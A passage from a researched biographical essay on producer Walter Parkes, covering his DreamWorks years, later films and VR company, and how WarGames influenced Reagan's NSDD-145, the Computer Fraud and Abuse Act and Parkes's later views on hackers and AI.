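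*Road Trip*, *Old School* and *Anchorman* earned several times what they cost, although *EuroTrip* lost money. Parkes did not favor cheap comedies. When Will Ferrell and Adam McKay pitched *Anchorman*, he told Ferrell that he was not a movie star. DreamWorks made the film after *Old School* and *Elf* had proved Parkes wrong. But Parkes could judge popular taste. In 2001 he and MacDonald watched the Japanese horror film *Ringu* and bought the remake rights within hours. *The Ring* became one of the studio's few franchises. By the end of 2002, the couple's films for all studios had grossed about $4.3 billion worldwide.

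### Running a studio while producing for it

By April 1999, DreamWorks had never released more than half a dozen films in a year. Its partners wanted nine a year, and a major studio typically released about 20. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that projects were stuck waiting for Parkes and MacDonald, who were busy with Spielberg's productions. Geffen said openly that the couple and Spielberg "can't make enough pictures", and that he wanted more films that involved none of them.

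The deal announced in May 2000 did little to separate running the division from producing films. It kept the couple in charge for six more years and let them produce an unspecified number of films for the division each year. Parkes argued that DreamWorks now had lasting relationships with enough filmmakers to keep films coming, so he and MacDonald could spend more time on their "first love", making their own. This proved too optimistic, as DreamWorks released an average of only six films a year from 2002, according to Smith (2005) in the *Newsweek* article *DreamWorks Sale*.

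Smith also reports that this led some filmmakers to complain that the couple were on set producing their own movies when they should have been approving other people's. Parkes and MacDonald repeatedly answered that the two jobs were compatible and that they had no conflict of interest.

The couple's denial answers one of the two charges better than the other. Whether they favored their own projects is a question of motive, and the evidence is mixed. Their deal gave them up to five percent of the revenues from films they produced, so they had a financial reason to prefer their own. LaPorte writes that the couple took De Luca around the talent agencies as the new head of production, then left him outside while they presented the films they were producing themselves. An agent told LaPorte that De Luca was "an afterthought".

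De Luca had disputed this years before the book came out. After the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Patrick Goldstein wrote about the conflict, De Luca (2004) replied in *COUNTERPUNCH; Thanks for the grade, let's move on* that Parkes's producing had never clashed with any other agenda and that Parkes had always given him the help he needed. His letter is hard to dismiss because he knew the situation far better than an agent from outside the studio. But he still worked for Parkes, and within a month Kay (2004) reported that he would leave in June, so the letter can't settle the matter.

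None of the three founders would talk to LaPorte, and she says Katzenberg told others not to. Thomson disliked her book but acknowledged that she was a dogged reporter. Her stories about Parkes come disproportionately from people who had reason to resent him, though the 1999 news report and MovieMaker also describe constant rewriting.

The charge about time is stronger. Geffen, a co-owner with reason to protect the company, made it himself, and whatever Parkes's intentions, his time in Malta kept him away from Los Angeles. His work on *Gladiator* may have helped a film that earned the studio a great deal. But a studio with its own distribution staff needs a steady supply of films to pay their salaries, and a few good films a year were not enough.

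The couple were only partly responsible for DreamWorks' troubles. The company started without a library of old films, which brought other studios television and video income when new releases failed. Its largest known loss in these years, $125 million on *Sinbad: Legend of the Seven Seas* (2003), came from Katzenberg's animation division and nearly bankrupted the company. Smith thought the main problem was that only one of the three founders, Katzenberg, wanted to run a studio.

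### Back to producing

Parkes and MacDonald gave up the studio job in 2005, before their six-year deal ran out. That December the founders agreed to sell DreamWorks to Viacom, the owner of Paramount, for a reported $1.6 billion. The couple most likely left because they preferred making their own films, as they had said in 2000. The studio's money troubles must have made running it less attractive, but it is unclear whether the founders also wanted a change.

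They formed Parkes/MacDonald Productions, now usually written Parkes + MacDonald, in 2005. The 2010 date in some accounts cannot be right, because the reference entry already gives the company's address and its credits stop in 2008. The later dates seem to come from the company's dealings with Abu Dhabi. According to LittleSis, the couple and the Abu Dhabi Media Company set up Parkes/MacDonald Imagenation in 2009 to pay for script development and help finance films. They announced a further joint venture in 2012.

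As independent producers they made *Sweeney Todd* (2007), *Flight* (2012) and *He Named Me Malala* (2015), a documentary about the Pakistani education campaigner Malala Yousafzai. Parkes was also an executive producer of *Free Solo* (2018), a documentary about a climber who uses no ropes. Some projects took more than a decade. In 2008 Parkes told MovieWeb that he had a wonderful script for *The Trial of the Chicago 7* but no director. He said a strike had prevented the rewrites Spielberg wanted, and Spielberg had moved on. The film came out in 2020. *Tulip Fever*, which DreamWorks was developing by about 2003, reached theaters in 2017.

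Parkes also co-founded and co-chairs Dreamscape Immersive, a virtual-reality company. Its customers wear headsets and walk around together inside a simulated world while sensors track their movements. Dreamscape Learn, an offshoot developed with Arizona State University, uses the same technology for teaching. It was still expanding in September 2026, when Campus Technology's *Montclair State U Partners with Dreamscape Learn on New VR Facility* (2026) described a new lab in New Jersey with a 26-seat classroom and a separate area where students can move freely. The equipment uses vibration and movement to imitate touch.

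Parkes has kept producing films. He was an executive producer of *Gladiator II* (2024), a sequel he and MacDonald had been planning since at least 2004, and of *She Rides Shotgun* (2025). He also produced the comedy *Deep Cover* (2025).

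## WarGames in Washington and Parkes's views on hacking, nuclear weapons and AI

Lasker arranged for President Reagan to see *WarGames*. As a child he had greeted the Reagans at his parents' Saturday-night parties, where the hosts often showed new films. Shortly before *WarGames* opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway and signaled that he would call her. He told MEL Magazine that he phoned her office the next day. The Reagans watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release.

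Mark Weinberg, then the assistant White House press secretary, watched WarGames with the Reagans. When a character demanded to speak to the president, everyone in the room turned to look at the telephone beside the couple. After the film ended, nobody spoke until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said it could and that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which David uses the ring from a soda can to get a free call from a pay phone.

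The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed what happened next in *Dark Territory*, his 2016 history of cyberwar. He drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, as he explained in the *New York Times* article *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016).

On Wednesday, 8 June, Reagan met three cabinet secretaries, his national security staff and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen WarGames. Nobody had, so he told them the plot in detail while some of the legislators hid their smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

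Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with the NSA. Latham, who had worked at the NSA, knew that it had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that those countries could someday do the same to the United States. His answer therefore concerned foreign spies more than teenagers. Kaplan describes no test of whether an outsider could reach NORAD's computers by telephone.

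### What NSDD-145 ordered

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he asked Vessey his question. Some later accounts of the film incorrectly give eighteen months.

The White House's 1984 directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information. Agencies also had to protect unclassified government information that could damage national security if it leaked, in proportion to the threat and the possible harm. The directive told the government only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies.

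Most of the new authority went to the Pentagon. Latham's office would chair a committee of about twenty agencies to write the detailed policies, and the secretary of defense would carry them out. The director of the NSA became "National Manager", with the power to examine government computers for weaknesses, approve all security standards and equipment, and review other agencies' security budgets every year. The director had to tell an agency's head before monitoring its systems.

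Kaplan writes that the directive would have put every computer in America under the NSA's watch, including those of businesses and private individuals. The signed text is narrower, since a company could decline the government's advice. But his reading has some basis, because the committee was supposed to identify private systems whose information mattered to national security. An earlier White House draft would also have had the government work with companies to find out how vulnerable those systems were.

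The first objections came from inside the executive branch. In a February 1984 critique, the CIA (1984) suggested that the attorney general should examine whether a military agency could properly set out to protect private information. It also warned that the whole government would have to use whatever equipment the NSA specified. The CIA had its own interest in objecting, because the directive would take away much of its control over its security. In another paper, CIA officials complained that the NSA's insistence on a right to inspect the CIA's system had for several years held up an agreement on linking the two agencies' secure telephones.

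### Why Congress overrode part of it

The public fight began later and concerned unclassified information. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group, the cabinet-level group that oversaw the directive, issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. The policy covered computers throughout the federal government, most of which hold nothing secret. Critics in Congress thought that a military intelligence agency should not control the release of unclassified information, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC.

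Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, led the opposition in the House. The opposition's bill, H.R. 145, had the same number as the directive. Latham and NSA director William Odom testified on it in February 1987. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, told legislators how the bill differed from the directive. Under the bill, the NSA would still lend its technical expertise, but the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, would have the final say over everything except classified and certain defense-related information.

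The House passed the bill in June 1987, after the national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, withdrew an earlier administration memorandum on the subject. Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988. In his statement, Reagan (1988) praised it as the foundation for a consistent approach to computer security but did not mention that it took back powers he had given the NSA. Agres (1988), in *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, quoted an information-industry executive who called the new law "a tremendous step forward".

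The rest of the directive remained in force. The interagency committee issued policies in July 1987, so MEL Magazine is mistaken in writing that privacy concerns kept it from ever forming. One of those policies, NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), set a minimum level of protection for the computers of federal agencies and their contractors. The government revised the directive in July 1990, as the National Security Council confirmed two years later in reply to a freedom-of-information request.

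### How much the film caused

Willis Ware, the RAND scientist who assured Lasker that a boy could plausibly reach NORAD's computer, had been warning about such break-ins since 1967. That April he gave a paper at a computer conference in New York, shortly before the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, launched the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ware argued that a computer in an isolated room was fairly safe, but that once many people could use it from unprotected places, a skilled intruder who got into one part of the network could go wherever he liked. He was particularly worried about defense contractors who wanted to save money by keeping classified and unclassified files on the same machine.

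ARPA's deputy director, Stephen Lukasik, showed the paper to the network's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts. Roberts begged him not to add a security requirement, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first airplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers. He also said the Russians would need decades to build anything similar. Kaplan thinks Roberts was right about the Russians, but he pointed out in *Going dark* (2016), a Long + Short interview about his book, that the United States spent those decades building whole systems with no provision for security.

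The NSA had its own reason to leave the flaws alone. Foreign governments used much of the same hardware and software, so flaws that endangered American computers also helped the NSA spy. Still, around the end of Carter's presidency, it set up a Computer Security Center to test the Defense Department's equipment. Several people at the Pentagon already knew the answer to Reagan's question when he asked it.

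They also had an existing policy to build on. In September 1983 a CIA officer forwarded an early draft of the directive, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a covering note to the agency's deputy director. The officer described the project as a rewrite of President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Carter's directive did not specifically deal with computers, and the officer highlighted their addition as a significant change. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a working group, which first met on 29 August, and the NSA had prepared a draft for it.

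The note does not mention *WarGames*, but an officer warning a superior about the NSA's ambitions had no need to bring up a film, and a first meeting twelve weeks after Reagan's question fits Kaplan's account well. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found that the directive followed the main thrust of a House subcommittee's own recommendations, so some policy on government computers would probably have come within a few years anyway. The film most likely made it come sooner by getting the president interested, and it may have helped add computers to what would otherwise have been a revision of rules about telephones and radio. It had much less effect on what the directive ordered, which reflects Latham's and the NSA's view of the problem.

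Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, noted that the Defense Department ignored Ware's warning for years, then heard it from a president who had seen a film Ware had advised on. Kaplan adds that Ware and Latham were old friends, and that Ware sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board. So Ware, who made the plot believable, had for years shared the same worry with Latham, who confirmed it to the president. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent opinions, although both men were in a position to know.

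David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames Effect" for cases in which scientists advise on a film in order to frighten the public into acting. The term fits the consultants on *Contagion* better than it fits Ware, who answered questions after Lasker approached him.

### The hacking laws

Congress also took up the film, and its influence there may have lasted longer. Media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who published the main study of the subject in 2008, described a "media panic" in which every major American news organization asked officials whether the plot could come true, as Mandel recounts. A real group of teenage hackers, the 414s, was also in the news.

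Schulte thought the film had such an effect because many Americans had bought home computers by then but few had modems, so most of them first learned about networks from films and the news. Meryl Alper cited this passage in This Cage Is Worms' *meryl alper on citations and elision* (2016) to show how closely Kaplan's framing resembled Schulte's earlier work. The historian Julian Zelizer made a similar point about ordinary viewers in WFDD's *The history of Hollywood and national security* (2026). Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions* points out that the film also had to show its audience step by step how a person uses a computer, a telephone and a modem to get into another machine.

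In *From outcast to hero and back*, a study of hackers in films and games, Dillon (2026) reports, relying on Schulte, that members of Congress saw *WarGames* and that speakers cited it in the hearings that led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act is still the main federal law against hacking. According to Bankston, committees watched clips and heard the film described as realistic. Congress had passed the first federal hacking provisions in 1984 as part of a larger crime bill.

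At the hearings, legislators used *WarGames* to explain hacking to one another. It is less clear whether they would have voted differently without the film, since the 414s gave them a real case to worry about. The film was also an odd guide to the threat. David does not want to harm anyone, and he causes most of the damage because the military has left a machine in charge of its missiles. A law against people like David addresses the hacking but not the military's reliance on the machine. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who taught the writers about war dialing, later called the 1986 act "something of a joke".

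### The claim about nuclear war

On 13 November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity such as nuclear weapons and AI, gave Parkes and Lasker its Future of Life Award. The award honors people who helped make the world much better but got little recognition at the time. They shared it with three people behind *The Day After*, Brandon Stoddard, who had the idea for the film, the writer Edward Hume and the director Nicholas Meyer. The television film follows people in Kansas through a nuclear war and its aftermath, and it drew more than 100 million viewers on ABC on 20 November 1983. *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023), the institute's announcement, states that *WarGames* and *The Day After* both "played a profound role in reducing the threat of nuclear war".

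The only government action the announcement cites for *WarGames* is NSDD-145, which it dates to eighteen months after the screening. The directive's declassified text concerns who can read or tamper with information and does not mention nuclear weapons. Lewis told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took weapons systems offline and put more people in the loop. He gave no evidence for this, and the Senate's 1980 inquiry into NORAD's false alarms had already stressed that only trained people could order a response.

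The institute makes a stronger case for *The Day After*. It claims that Reagan's memoirs show that the film changed his mind and led him to sign the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range missiles. Meyer told StarTalk that Reagan came to power believing the United States could win a nuclear war. Kaplan's history partly supports Meyer. When Reagan first heard how deeply American spies had penetrated the Soviet military's communications, he was captivated by the thought that the United States might win, perhaps quickly.

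But Kaplan dates Reagan's change of course mainly to his second term, especially after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. During the first term, when both films came out, Reagan kept encouraging the campaign against Soviet communications. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that he was also considering reports that Soviet leaders had feared an American attack in 1983. He concluded that they might really be scared of the United States, and he wanted to talk to them face to face.

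Weinberg rejects the idea. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for enjoyment and had formed his opinions about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union well before any of the Camp David screenings. As a former press aide, Weinberg has reason to protect Reagan from the suggestion that Hollywood made his foreign policy, and the question to Vessey shows that a film could at least prompt Reagan to seek information. Weinberg does accept that *WarGames* "reinforced" the president's commitment to reducing the nuclear threat.

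*The Day After* may have been one of several influences on a treaty that came four years later. The case that *WarGames* had a similar influence is much weaker. It showed a very large audience how a computer error could start a war, and this may have done some good that nobody can now measure. The evidence supports only an effect on computer security.

Parkes's statement for the award was more modest than the institute's. He said that writing the film had led him and Lasker to "the undeniable truth about the existential threat posed by nuclear weapons". On StarTalk he said that both policymakers and the public find complex issues hard to grasp, so stories have a role. He added that stories can also do great harm, and that many false ones were then very influential.

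### Parkes on hackers and AI

Parkes learned the directive's origin only when Kaplan interviewed him for *Dark Territory*. He discussed it on a March 2016 podcast, which The Christian Science Monitor summarized in *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*. He had long worried that he and Lasker had made heroes of people who are often very destructive, and the news came as a relief. He called it the "grand daddy" of examples of fiction affecting policy. He was also pleased that *WarGames* and *Sneakers* had drawn people into computer security and "didn't just create the forerunners of the Sony hack".

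The directive doesn't really resolve his worry, because a film can prompt a president to tighten security and still give a teenager the idea of breaking in. The people who went into computer security because of the films are better evidence in his favor, though nobody has counted them or the people who started breaking into computers because of the films.

He sounded less relieved a year later at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, on the panel *Narratives for the Digital Age* (SXSW, 2017). "But the thing we didn't think about was the dark side of David Lightman," he said, as quoted in Robertson's *The co-writer of WarGames says he didn’t anticipate the dark side* (2017). David belonged to a time when a hacker could be a likable rebel, and the writers never imagined how completely the world's systems would merge into one network. Parkes admitted he had sometimes felt guilty about romanticizing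 hackers.

On the same panel he described a young director's idea for a remake in which David realizes how much power he has and starts handing out justice, and sometimes acting selfishly, in the name of social equality. This David sounds a lot like Cosmo, the villain of *Sneakers*, so Parkes was a little hard on himself when he said that the two films had never captured the destructive side of hacking. His guilt about romanticizing hacking fits the cheerful ending of *Sneakers* better.

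Parkes thought *WarGames* got one big thing right, that people in garages and bedrooms would change the world more than IBM, the telephone company or the government would. He was half right. Many of the companies that followed did start that way, but the network that made hacking a worldwide problem grew out of a Pentagon project, and Ware saw the danger while working at a research institute funded by the Air Force.

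Parkes spoke most fully about AI in the 2023 StarTalk interview. He said that people were still relying on tropes from the last twenty years, such as those in James Cameron's films (the first *Terminator* actually came out in 1984), and that AI was "a much more complex issue than that". He wondered whether a story could approach the subject differently. But *WarGames* had not started as a film about a concept, and he doubted that anyone can set out to make one, because the result tends to be rigid.

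People had brought Parkes and Lasker many proposals for sequels, and Parkes thought there was probably a good story in Joshua, the program from the first film, having survived online ever since. It would have spent the decades learning and finding its way around while the virtual and physical worlds grew harder to tell apart. That blurring of the two worlds is close to his own virtual-reality business. The idea also returns to the original film's best question, because Joshua could not tell a game from a war in 1983 and would now live among people who have a similar difficulty. Parkes did not say whether this Joshua would be dangerous.

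In the same conversation he claimed that many current cybersecurity laws stem from the Camp David screening, but the screening led to a directive, part of which Congress overrode. The hacking laws came from Congress, whose members had seen the film themselves.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, gave Parkes its Impact Through Storytelling Award in 2025 and released a 49-minute interview with him on 24 March. Its summary, *National Security Hollywood Style* (2025), covers Reagan's question, the directive and the power of storytelling, but does not mention AI.

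Parkes does not appear to have taken a public position on AI policy, including the regulation of AI companies and the military's use of AI. The closest he has come is the message he and Lasker put into *WarGames*, that people should keep control of nuclear weapons.
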